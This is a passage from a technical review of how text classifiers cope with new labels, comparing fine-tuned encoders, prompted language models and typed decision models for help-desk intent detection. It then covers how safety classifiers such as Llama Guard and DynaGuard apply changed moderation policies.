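| Bank calls → sentiment | 5 | 28.3 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 45.8 |
| Sentiment → names | 0 | 0.4 | 7.9 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
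| Sentiment → names | 5 | 1.1 | 11.4 | 17.3 | 21.5 |

Shuffling helped a lot on the bank calls when the prompt contained five examples of the new task. It made little difference without examples, which is the company's situation with privacy. Shuffling also lowered scores on the task used for training. When that task was sentiment, the model scored 61.1 on it without examples after ordinary training and 46.4 after shuffled training.

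One likely reason for the lower scores is that shuffling teaches the model to ignore what a label's name normally means. A company that has a good name for a label but no examples of it would want the model to use that meaning. A milder version would swap labels for synonyms, as Maheshwari and Raina did, so that the wording varies but the names stay accurate. Shuffling makes more sense when the labels are internal codes and the prompt has to define them anyway.

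Training on more labels can also help. *Prompt the Unseen* compared training sets cut to the same size by keeping either fewer examples of every label or all the examples of fewer labels. Keeping every label worked better at all five sizes tested, from 50% of the data down to 1%. With half the data and all the labels, accuracy on unseen labels hardly fell.

The company has only three labels, but it could divide its old tickets into finer ones, such as refunds, duplicate charges, lost parcels and forgotten passwords. It could also add public datasets with other labels, and vary which labels each prompt lists and their order. "Privacy" should stay off these lists until the company has tickets that belong under it, because training would otherwise teach the model to reject that label. The earlier results from *MetaICL* suggest the gains may be modest, since training on dozens of tasks helped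 direct scoring on average but hurt it on unfamiliar subjects.

The company can also follow the classification training with general instruction data, meaning varied written requests with suitable responses. Martin and Roger found that trained models tended to answer the old question when given a new one, and this further training largely fixed the problem. The data doesn't include privacy tickets, so the company could use it before the first deletion request arrives.

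## Changing the label set of a working classifier

When a customer asks an assistant "what's my balance?", the assistant has to work out which action to take. This task is called *intent detection*, and each possible action is an intent. The list of intents changes when an app gains a feature, or when a supplier of assistants takes on a client with its own list of actions. The help desk has the same problem, because it routes each category of ticket to a different team.

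### Swapping one list of intents for another

Rodrigues and Vas tested the effect of changing the whole list of labels. They split the 150 intents in CLINC150, which cover ten subject areas, into two sets of 75, as if they belonged to two apps. They trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on the first set only. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, no training examples, only the list of intents for the app it was serving.

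| Model | Accuracy on first set | Accuracy on second set |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the first set | 96.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, given the relevant list | 94.3% | 93.9% |

RoBERTa had to score zero on the second label set because its head has no rows for those labels. That score doesn't measure how well RoBERTa would do with a new head and some examples. Claude's two scores are close because it had no task training on either label set. CLINC150 has been public since 2019, though, so Claude may have been trained on some of it in pretraining.

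Swapping label lists is also easier than adding a label, because Claude never had to choose among both lists at once. The company that adds privacy keeps its three old labels, so its classifier must choose among old and new labels together. A closer test in the same paper gave Claude all 150 intents and an "out of scope" option. Claude's accuracy on requests that had a correct intent was 89.2%, about five points lower than in the swap. RoBERTa reached 96.0% after training on all 150. Rodrigues and Vas did not test a pair scorer that reads label descriptions, which could also have switched lists without retraining.

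Rodrigues works for Celabe, and the paper draws on experience running a commercial voice platform where each customer has its own intents, the setting where the language model looks best. The paper also openly reports the cases where the model does worse than the alternative.

### Accuracy, delay and cost when the labels stay the same

One of those cases is ATIS, a set of questions about air travel with nearly 5,000 training examples. RoBERTa scored 95.9% and Claude 84.1%. Even logistic regression on word counts reached 95.2%. About 71% of the test questions have the label "flight", and some labels are combinations, such as flight plus airfare. Claude often answered with plausible combinations that differed from the official ones. A company's own labels may follow equally odd rules, which a model can learn from labelled examples.

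On all of CLINC150, RoBERTa scored 89.1% and Claude 88.5%, a statistical tie. Of the 5,500 test requests, 1,000 fit none of the intents. The models' scores differed widely both on these requests and on the other 4,500, but in opposite directions, so the differences nearly cancel out in the overall score.

| Model | Requests with an intent | Requests with none | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 96.0% | 58.1% | 89.1% |
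| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.2% | 85.6% | 88.5% |

Which model wins therefore depends on the share s of requests that fit no intent. The two are equal when

96.0(1 − s) + 58.1s = 89.2(1 − s) + 85.6s

which gives s = 0.198, close to the 18% in this test set. If only 5% of requests fit no intent, RoBERTa leads by 94.1% to 89.0%. Rodrigues and Vas also tried requests transcribed from very noisy speech, where Claude kept 92.5% accuracy and the word-count classifier fell to 80.0%. They did not run RoBERTa in that test.

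RoBERTa took a median of 2.4 milliseconds per request and Claude took 981, about 400 times as long. One in twenty calls to Claude took 1,787 milliseconds or more. Claude cost $0.25 per thousand requests. The paper puts RoBERTa's cost at zero, which leaves out the cost of the computer it runs on. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, ran fine-tuned encoders as a cloud service and still found them 10 to 100 times cheaper and faster than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four datasets with fixed labels. The encoders' accuracy was competitive and often better. A company can also keep its own encoder unchanged for years, while a provider may update a hosted model at any time.

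The delay has shrunk since then. *Typed decision models*, a kind of hosted model that first appeared in September 2026, don't write an answer. They read the text together with the possible labels and output only how probable each label is. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (Weisser and Lukassen, 2026) compared 16 of them with seven prompted language models at recognising customers who intend to leave. The six best answered in 0.26 to 0.60 seconds, while models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 0.95 to 1.51 seconds, and they cost less than five cents per thousand decisions. Their F1 scores were 0.93 to 0.95, and the best language model scored 0.94. Two simple classifiers trained on about 250 messages answered within 9 milliseconds but scored only 0.62 and 0.65.

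Trained classifiers still perform best when there is plenty of labelled data. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) compares several kinds of model on the same requests. In the table, DeBERTa is a newer encoder in the BERT family, Gemma 4 is an open language model from Google, and Jev was the first typed decision model. The last column shows how well a model's top probability separates requests that fit an intent from those that don't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

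| Model | CLINC150, 150 intents | Banking77, 77 intents | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 95.3% | 95.0% | 0.989 |
| Small frozen encoder with a trained head | 94.8% | 93.7% | 0.955 |
| Gemma 4 31B, prompted | 94.2% | 82.1% | 0.925 |
| Jev, no training on the task | 91.3% | 82.1% | 0.921 |

On CLINC150 the difference between DeBERTa and Gemma is not significant, but on Banking77 the trained models lead by more than 11 points. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) replaced the methods in published classification studies with decision models, and three of these models scored below the original methods on all 17 "convention" test sets. Edwards and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, had already found that small fine-tuned models could beat larger prompted ones across 16 datasets, so the pattern has continued despite two years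 of improvement in language models.

Models that take their labels as input also lose some accuracy as the list grows. On the same CLINC150 requests, Jev scored 99.0% with five options and 91.3% with all 150. Asking for the subject area first and then the intent lowered accuracy to 67.3%, because Jev often chose the wrong area.

### Rejecting requests that fit no label

A company with a fixed head can at least keep deletion requests away from the billing team by rejecting every request whose top probability falls below a threshold. The last column above shows that fine-tuned DeBERTa's probabilities are the best basis for this. Claude had higher recall than RoBERTa on out-of-scope requests (85.6% against 58.1%), but that comparison did not test a threshold. RoBERTa learned "out of scope" as an extra label and rejected a request only when that label scored highest.

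The threshold still has to be right. Rafe and Das set Jev's threshold so that about 5% of the accepted in-scope answers were wrong, and Jev then accepted 31% of the out-of-scope requests. Adding an explicit "out of scope" option cut this to 19.5%. Some models rarely choose such an option. Four small decision models chose it for at most 16.5% of the out-of-scope requests, while one 27-billion-parameter language model chose it for 88%. A long list of intents may contribute to the problem. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), every language model detected out-of-scope requests better when given a shorter list.

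Deletion requests may be harder to reject than these test requests, because they mention accounts and passwords just as login tickets do. The company should set its threshold using real tickets that fit none of the classifier's labels.

Someone also needs to read the rejected tickets. *Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for Open-World Intent Discovery Under an evolving Label Space* (2026) describes a system that flags requests with new intents and tries to extend the label set automatically. Most of the requests it flagged did have new intents, but the groups it put them in had almost no relation to the true intents. A person who reads the rejected tickets can name the new category and collect its first labelled examples at the same time.

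### Adding a row from a few examples

Those first examples are enough to compute a row for the head without any training. The method is *weight imprinting*. The program turns each of the n privacy tickets into a vector h_i, scales the vectors to length 1, averages them and scales the average to length 1:

m = (1/n) Σ_i h_i / ‖h_i‖, w_privacy = m / ‖m‖

*Robust Weight Imprinting* (2025) traces this idea to work by Qi and colleagues in 2018. The paper also groups a label's examples into clusters and gives each cluster its own row, which helps in some cases with little data. Separate rows could suit a label like privacy, which might cover both deletion requests and complaints about marketing emails.

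The old rows need the same scaling, because a longer row produces larger scores. Suppose the billing row has length 3 and the new privacy row has length 1. A ticket with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to billing and 0.9 to privacy gets scores proportional to 1.2 and 0.9, so it goes to billing. Scaling every row to length 1 corrects this, but it can also change how the head sorts the old labels, so the head needs retesting.

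An average of a few tickets can misrepresent the rest. Rodrigues and Vas tested a related method that gives each request the label of its nearest example. With five examples per intent, it scored 64.2% on CLINC150 and 28.1% on ATIS. This is a harder test than adding one row to a well-trained head, because every intent had only five examples.

Fine-tuning the encoder can also make it harder to add a label. When training drives the loss close to zero, the vectors of examples with the same label gather around a single point. An encoder trained this far on billing, delivery and login may have lost the differences that would distinguish privacy from those labels. A general-purpose encoder that the company never fine-tuned doesn't have this problem.

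### Retraining the head

With more examples, the company can train all four rows together. If it trained on the privacy tickets alone, every step would lower the scores of the three old labels. *Continual Learning for Acoustic Event Classification* (2025) describes the result, *catastrophic forgetting*, as a dramatic drop in performance on what a model learned earlier. The usual protection is to mix old examples into the new training data. For a company with a few thousand tickets, retraining on all of them is simplest.

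If the encoder stays frozen, the company can store each ticket's vector and retrain only the head. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) estimates that storing the vectors for 1,000 classes takes about 20 gigabytes with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 1.7 megabytes for a method that keeps only summary statistics for each class. The difference hardly matters at a help desk, where the vectors for 5,000 tickets take up less than 8 megabytes if a small encoder produces 384 numbers per ticket. Since a small frozen encoder came within 1.3 points of fine-tuned DeBERTa on both intent datasets, retraining only the head is a good default for a label set that changes a few times a year.

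To measure how many examples retraining takes, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, trained two models on growing numbers of examples until they clearly beat Jev, which used none. The models were DeBERTa and a 4-billion-parameter language model with a small trained adapter. The example counts are totals across all labels.

| Task | Labels | Examples for DeBERTa | Examples for the adapter |
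|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 100 to 250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial news | 3 | 250 to 500 | 100 or fewer |
| Question types | 6 | 1,000 to 2,500 | 500 to 2,500 |
| Home assistant | 64 | 2,500 to 5,000 | 500 to 2,500 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | More than 14,939 | 500 to 2,500, narrowly |

With only 100 examples, DeBERTa was 76.3 points behind Jev on CLINC150, partly because 50 of the 150 intents had no examples. The last two rows make Jev look stronger than it would be in use, because Iqbal and colleagues offered only 18 to 22 labels for each request and always included the right one. With all 150 intents available, Rafe and Das found DeBERTa four points ahead.

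A new label can also change the meaning of the old ones. *Improving Generalization in Intent Detection* (2025) points out that a new intent may split or recombine earlier ones. Any deletion requests that staff once filed under billing still carry that label, so retraining would give the head conflicting labels for the same kind of request. Searching the old billing tickets for words like "delete" and "erase" is a quick way to find many of these requests.

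### Letting a language model label the tickets

The company can also have a prompted language model label its unlabelled tickets, then train a new head on those labels. This combines the language model's ability to use a new label name with the speed of a fixed head.

One of Rafe and Das's datasets shows how closely a trained classifier can copy a language model's labels. The model answered each question about customer service, invoices and similar work three times, and the researchers treated its combined answer as correct. After training on these labels, DeBERTa agreed with them on 79.3% of new questions, while Jev agreed on 73.2%. These figures measure agreement with the language model, which can itself be wrong. If it sends every complaint about marketing emails to the wrong category, the new head will learn to do the same.

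When a label is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct labels. Suppose 100 of 5,000 tickets are about privacy. If a language model finds 90 of them and wrongly labels 2% of the other 4,900 as privacy, 98 of the 188 tickets with that label are wrong. Labelling all 5,000 costs about $1.25 at Claude Haiku's price, so the company can afford to have a person check the 188. It should also check a sample of the remaining tickets, which include the ten privacy tickets the model missed.

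### Using both kinds of model

Labelled examples are also useful in a prompt. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, searched a pool of labelled texts for those most similar to each new text and added up to three per label to the prompt. This raised Jev's accuracy by 6 to 11 points with balanced pools, but by only 3.1 points when the pool had just five examples per label. Adding examples did not help every model, and one lost 14.5 points. Wrong labels were more consistently harmful. When 30% of the pool had a plausible but wrong label, Jev lost 7.0 points and six other models lost 12.6 on average. The misfiled deletion requests would therefore do harm in a prompt too.

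Bodner also tested one-line descriptions of the labels, which added 10.7 to 25.0 points for Jev when the label names were vague or invented and almost nothing when they were clear. *REIC* (2025) extends the retrieval idea by fine-tuning a language model to use the retrieved examples. This combination beat a fine-tuned RoBERTa, which would have needed extensive retraining for each new intent.

Another arrangement, a *cascade*, keeps the fixed head for easy tickets and sends the doubtful ones to a language model. Rafe and Das give its accuracy as

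A = A₁ + eΔ

where A₁ is the first model's accuracy, e is the share of requests it passes on, and Δ is how much more accurate the second model is on those requests. In one of their tests, a small decision model with some CLINC150 training scored 86.3% alone. It passed 30% of requests to Gemma 4, and accuracy rose to 94.2%, so Gemma must have been about 26 points better on the doubtful ones. The cascade matched Gemma's own accuracy at 37% of its cost. Weisser and Lukassen describe a similar result from 2024, in which Arora and colleagues came within about 2% of a language model's accuracy at half the delay.

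The cascade also helps when a label is new, because the language model's list can include privacy from the first day, before the head has a row for it. But the language model receives only the tickets on which the head has low confidence. If the head assigns "delete my payment details" to billing with high confidence, the ticket isn't passed to the language model and the error isn't corrected.

### Choosing a method

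The order of the following steps matters because a strict limit on delay or data sharing can rule out the most accurate method. The numbers are rough guides.

1. **Set the limits on delay and cost.** A hosted language model takes about a second and a typed decision model about a third of one. Tickets can wait that long, but a voice assistant may not be able to. Cost matters less at this scale: 100,000 tickets a month would cost $25 with Claude Haiku. If messages can't leave the company, the choice is between a fixed head and an open model on its own hardware.
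2. **Estimate how often the labels change.** If they change every week, or each customer has a different list, use a model that reads its labels as text. If they change a few times a year, keep the fixed head and use a language model to cover the gap after each change.
3. **Count the checked examples of the new label.** With none, write a clear name and description, and send doubtful tickets to a language model. With about five to 50, put similar examples in the prompt or try an imprinted row. From about 100, retrain the head and compare it with the language model on tickets that neither has used. Fine-tuning the whole encoder makes more sense once most labels have that many.
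4. **Relabel the old tickets that now belong to the new label.** This comes before any retraining, and before the old tickets go into a pool of examples.
5. **Retest every label and reset the thresholds.** A confidence setting can stop working when the list grows. One decision model came with a setting fitted on short lists, and with 150 options it raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 5 to 38 percentage points.

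The help desk has three old labels, thousands of tickets and no need for an instant answer. It can keep its classifier, have a language model choose among all four labels for tickets the classifier is unsure about, and have staff check every ticket the model labels as privacy. If 2% of 5,000 monthly tickets are about privacy and most of those reach the language model, the company will have about 100 examples within a month or two and can then retrain the head.

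## Safety classifiers given a new policy

A company that runs a chatbot often uses a second model, called a safety classifier, to check customers' messages and the chatbot's replies for harmful content. The classifier applies a *policy*, a written list of categories such as violence, hate speech and self-harm, with notes on what each covers. It usually answers "safe" or "unsafe", and sometimes names the category. Policies change as often as ticket categories do, so the classifier must be able to apply rules it has no examples of.

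Older moderation services have fixed categories. At the end of 2023 OpenAI's service had eleven, Google's Perspective had six and Microsoft's Azure had four, and customers could not add their own. Newer classifiers take the policy as part of the prompt, so anyone can change it by editing the text. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where this would have helped. Air Canada had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake, and none of the standard lists of harms covers refunds.

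A new policy can differ from the old one in three ways, which most tests mix together:

| Change | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed category | "Harassment" covers insults aimed at a person | "Personal attacks" covers the same insults |
| New harm | No rule about refunds | The chatbot must not promise a refund |
| Redrawn boundary | Mild swearing is acceptable | All swearing is forbidden |

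A renamed category should be the easiest change for a classifier to handle, because the right answers stay the same. A new harm should be harder, because the model has to apply a rule from its description alone. A redrawn boundary may be harder still, because the model has already learned the old answer for the same content.

### Llama Guard

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of a classifier that takes its policy from the prompt. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about three-quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and replies, using six categories of harm. The input contains the categories and their descriptions, followed by the conversation. The model's first output token is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that token gives a score. If the answer is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories.

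Inan and colleagues varied the list during training so that the model would keep reading it:

- They removed a random number of categories that the example did not violate.
- In other examples they removed every category that the example did violate, and changed the correct answer to "safe".
- They shuffled the category numbers.

Removing the violated categories does the most to encourage the model to use the list. A request for help with a burglary is "unsafe" when the list includes criminal planning and "safe" when it doesn't, so the model can't determine the correct label from the request alone.

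The researchers then tested Llama Guard on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own categories. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about the same as the fraction of examples that are harmful.

| Classifier | Score on OpenAI's test set |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard, with its own policy | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard, with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions | 0.847 |
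| Llama Guard, with descriptions and 2 to 4 examples per category | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.856 |
| Perspective | 0.787 |

Llama Guard scored only 0.01 higher with the new categories than with the wrong policy. The two policies cover many of the same harms, so the test mostly shows that the model can recognise familiar harms under other names. The examples helped more and put Llama Guard ahead of OpenAI's service on OpenAI's own data. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, Llama Guard scored 0.626 with a description of the new policy, compared with 0.588 for OpenAI's service and 0.532 for Perspective.

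The results on Llama Guard's own test set show more clearly how poorly a classifier can do on a category it lacks. For prompts about guns and illegal weapons, Llama Guard scored 0.798, OpenAI's service 0.035 and Perspective 0.054. Guessing would give the two services about 0.02. The services also had the easier task, because they only had to separate weapons prompts from safe ones, while Llama Guard also had to separate them from prompts about other harms. But Llama Guard had trained on weapons prompts, so its score doesn't show how well it handles a harm that was absent from its training examples.

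Training on one policy also made it easier to learn another. Llama Guard needed only 20% of ToxicChat's training data to match a Llama 2 model trained on all of it. Part of this advantage may come from Llama Guard's earlier training on the answer format, since Llama 2 produced only malformed answers before it was trained on ToxicChat.

### Reasoning from the policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that reason about a supplied policy before answering. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) includes a test in which the model receives several policies at once, and an answer counts as correct only if the model classifies the text correctly under every policy. The report also gives F1 scores on ToxicChat and on the OpenAI test set that Inan and colleagues used.

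| Model | Correct under all policies | OpenAI test set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, the larger starting model | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, the smaller starting model | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal model | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |

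A score of 46.3% implies higher accuracy on each individual policy. With ten policies and independent errors, for example, that accuracy would be about 92.6%. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were or whether the models had trained on them. The results show that training improved the models' use of policies, but they don't show how accurate the models are on an unfamiliar policy.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that building one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. The reasoning also takes time and computing power, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner checks, much like the cascade for support tickets.

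In its announcement, OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for subtle subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for uses where label quality matters more than speed. A new rule usually starts with no examples, so it fits the second case. Developers can also share policies as text. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers teen safety policies written as prompts for the model.

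### Renamed categories

In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) tested how well a classifier performs on renamed and regrouped categories. Their 3-billion-parameter model answers one yes/no question about a text or image, such as "Does this content promote violence?" They designed the test categories separately from the training categories. For example, the training list has 15 categories related to hate, and the test list has four. Ten of the 12 broad groups in the test have a loose counterpart in training, so most of the harms are familiar even though the names and divisions are new.

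The test also checks whether the model can tell similar harms apart. For each category, a language model wrote one text that fits it and another that fits only a neighbouring category. For example, a text about kidnapping should get "no" when the question is about physical violence. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is nearly seven times its size and writes out its reasoning before answering.

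On a separate validation set, the model trained on public safety data alone had an F1 of 61.1%. Adding generated examples that contrast neighbouring categories raised F1 to 84.4%, and merging several trained versions of the model raised it to 88.7%. About 62% of the correct answers were "yes", so a model that always output "yes" would have an F1 of about 77%, higher than the model trained on public data alone.

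A policy's wording affects these classifiers too, even when its meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four language models on 150 records of AI agents' actions, using reworded policies that annotators had checked for equivalence. The rewording changed some verdicts, and the size of the effect depended on both the model and the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the four under one policy and the most affected under another.

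### New harms

Hoover and colleagues built DynaBench to test classifiers on rules outside the usual safety categories. They collected about 5,000 rules, such as "Do not give discounts", and combined them into 40,000 policies for training. The test set has 543 examples, designed by hand, and shares no rules with the training set. Half of its policies have ten or more rules, and the longest has 91. For each example, the classifier has to decide whether a chatbot broke any rule in the policy.

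| Model | Average F1 on six safety tests | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | 72.1 | 13.1 |
| WildGuard, another safety classifier | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| DynaGuard-8B, trained on DynaBench and safety data | 81.1 | 73.1 |

Two classifiers that did well on familiar harms missed most violations of the new rules, while a general-purpose model did much better. The test setup may explain part of LlamaGuard3's low score. Hoover and colleagues gave it the whole policy as a single extra category called "Policy Violations", unlike the categories in its training data.

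They also trained several versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on different data to find the source of DynaGuard's advantage. The first three used the same number of examples.

| Training data | F1 on WildGuard's safety test | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Safety data | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| DynaBench | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| Half of each, with more examples | 74.5 | 71.8 |

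Training on more examples of standard harms helped little with new rules. Training on varied rules helped with both new rules and standard harms, even though the DynaBench training data contained no safety categories. This fits the earlier finding that training on more labels helps a model classify with labels it hasn't seen.

DynaGuard's feedback also improved results on IFEval, a test of whether a chatbot follows precise requests. Ministral-8B's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8% when it received DynaGuard's explanations of its violations and answered again. Three older safety classifiers brought no improvement.

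Services with fixed categories can miss a new harm completely. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 safety classifiers on examples built from more than 150 real policy documents. On the finance examples, which included insider trading and money laundering, OpenAI's text moderation service and Azure both had an F1 of zero, while IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian scored 90.4. Missing categories are probably not the only reason for the zeros, because OpenAI's service scored only 10 to 12 on social media, where its categories should fit better.

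### How far does policy training carry over?

Pham, Vu and colleagues (*UNIGUARD*, 2026) tested whether training on some policies helps with others. They trained UniGuard, a classifier with 0.6 billion parameters, on 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including single messages, conversations and records of AI agents' actions. This training included no custom policies. They then trained another version that also had policies from the training set of PolicyGuardBench, a test of whether an agent's actions broke a given policy. The third test in the table, ATBench, covers agents' safety without custom policies.

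| Test | F1 without added policies | F1 with added policies |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench | 64.78 | 70.26 |
| DynaBench | 74.93 | 75.32 |
| ATBench | 66.40 | 66.54 |

The added policies raised the score on PolicyGuardBench by 5.5 points but barely changed the other two scores. Pham and colleagues explain that the training policies come from the same domain as those in PolicyGuardBench. A company that trains on its old refund rules might therefore see a gain on new refund rules, but should not expect one on rules about medical advice. DynaBench may also have left little room for improvement, since the much larger GPT-5.2 scored only 76.90.

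PolicyGuardBench scores are hard to compare between papers. Pham and colleagues report 59.25 for DynaGuard-4B, while Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) report 77.02 for the same model in *LPG*. Differences in the prompts or settings could explain a gap this large, so a company should test any model it is considering on its own policy.

Pham and colleagues do not claim that UniGuard can handle entirely new policies or areas of safety. The other tests are similarly limited because, although their rules may be new to the classifier, discounts, refunds and insider trading are common subjects in pretraining text. Together, the tests therefore provide little evidence about how a classifier would handle a harm that first appeared after the model's pretraining.

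### Redrawn boundaries

A classifier can score well on DynaBench by flagging replies that would look wrong under almost any policy. To check for this, Li and colleagues took examples that broke a rule and removed only that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct answer. Qwen3-4B changed its answer to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%, although it had been trained on thousands of policies. It also lost 7.4 points of accuracy on another test when the same rules were reordered.

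The comparison with Qwen3-4B without reasoning is not quite fair, because that model missed most violations to begin with and may just favour "safe". With reasoning, though, its F1 was 55.1, close to DynaGuard's 56.6, and it still responded far more than DynaGuard to the missing rule. Llama Guard's training included examples like these, with the violated category removed, and DynaGuard might benefit from them too.

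The clearest evidence on redrawn policy boundaries comes from *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which paired each of 265 images with several policies, so that nearly every image was acceptable under one and forbidden under another. For example, a medical policy might allow nudity in a teaching image that a family policy forbids. Besides F1, the paper reports a paired score that gives credit only when a model changes its answer correctly for the same image. The paper's own model, also called PolicyShiftGuard, was trained on policies like those in the first half of the test, while the second half used policies held out from training.

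| Model | First half: F1 | First half: paired score | Held-out policies: F1 | Held-out policies: paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 29.2 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 | 45.4 | 74.2 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 85.6 | 79.0 | 47.8 | 50.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 73.8 | 67.0 | 70.4 |

Llama Guard 4 almost never adjusted its answer to the policy. PolicyShiftGuard adjusted much better after training on pairs in which the same image breaks one policy and satisfies another, but its F1 fell by 20 to 38 points on the held-out policies. Gemini did better on those policies and human accuracy rose slightly, from 88% to 90%, so they were not harder in general. The larger version of PolicyShiftGuard kept most of its paired score, while the smaller one lost more than a third.

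This may be easier for text classifiers. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, the language models generally changed their verdicts in the right direction when the policy became stricter or more lenient. That is weaker evidence than a paired test, since a model's verdicts can shift in the right direction overall while many individual verdicts are still wrong.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares two safety classifiers with general-purpose models from the same families. The task was to apply the policy of the social network Bluesky to real posts with text and images, which the researchers labelled themselves. On 1,000 random posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own policy and 0.24 with Bluesky's, while the general-purpose Llama 4 reached 0.44. Shieldstral scored 0.13 and its general-purpose counterpart 0.35. Gemini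 3.5 had the highest score, 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system.

Only 2.7% of those posts broke the rules, so the scores depend on about 27 harmful posts. The low share also explains how Shieldstral could do well in its own test and badly here. It found 96% of the harmful posts but flagged 34% of all posts, so only 7% of its flags were right. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, most of them harmful, it scored 0.91, the same as its counterpart. A company that receives mostly harmless messages should therefore test a safety classifier on those as well as on harmful ones.

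Given only short definitions of the labels, the models flagged far more posts than the human reviewers did. Adding rules about what each label covers and excludes roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Past decisions can also show a model where the boundary lies. With typical examples of each label instead of the detailed policy, Gemini scored 0.59, almost the same as with the policy, but at 2.7 times the cost. For a company that decides to forbid all swearing, it would be cheaper to start with a few sentences about quoted complaints and product names that contain rude words than with examples.
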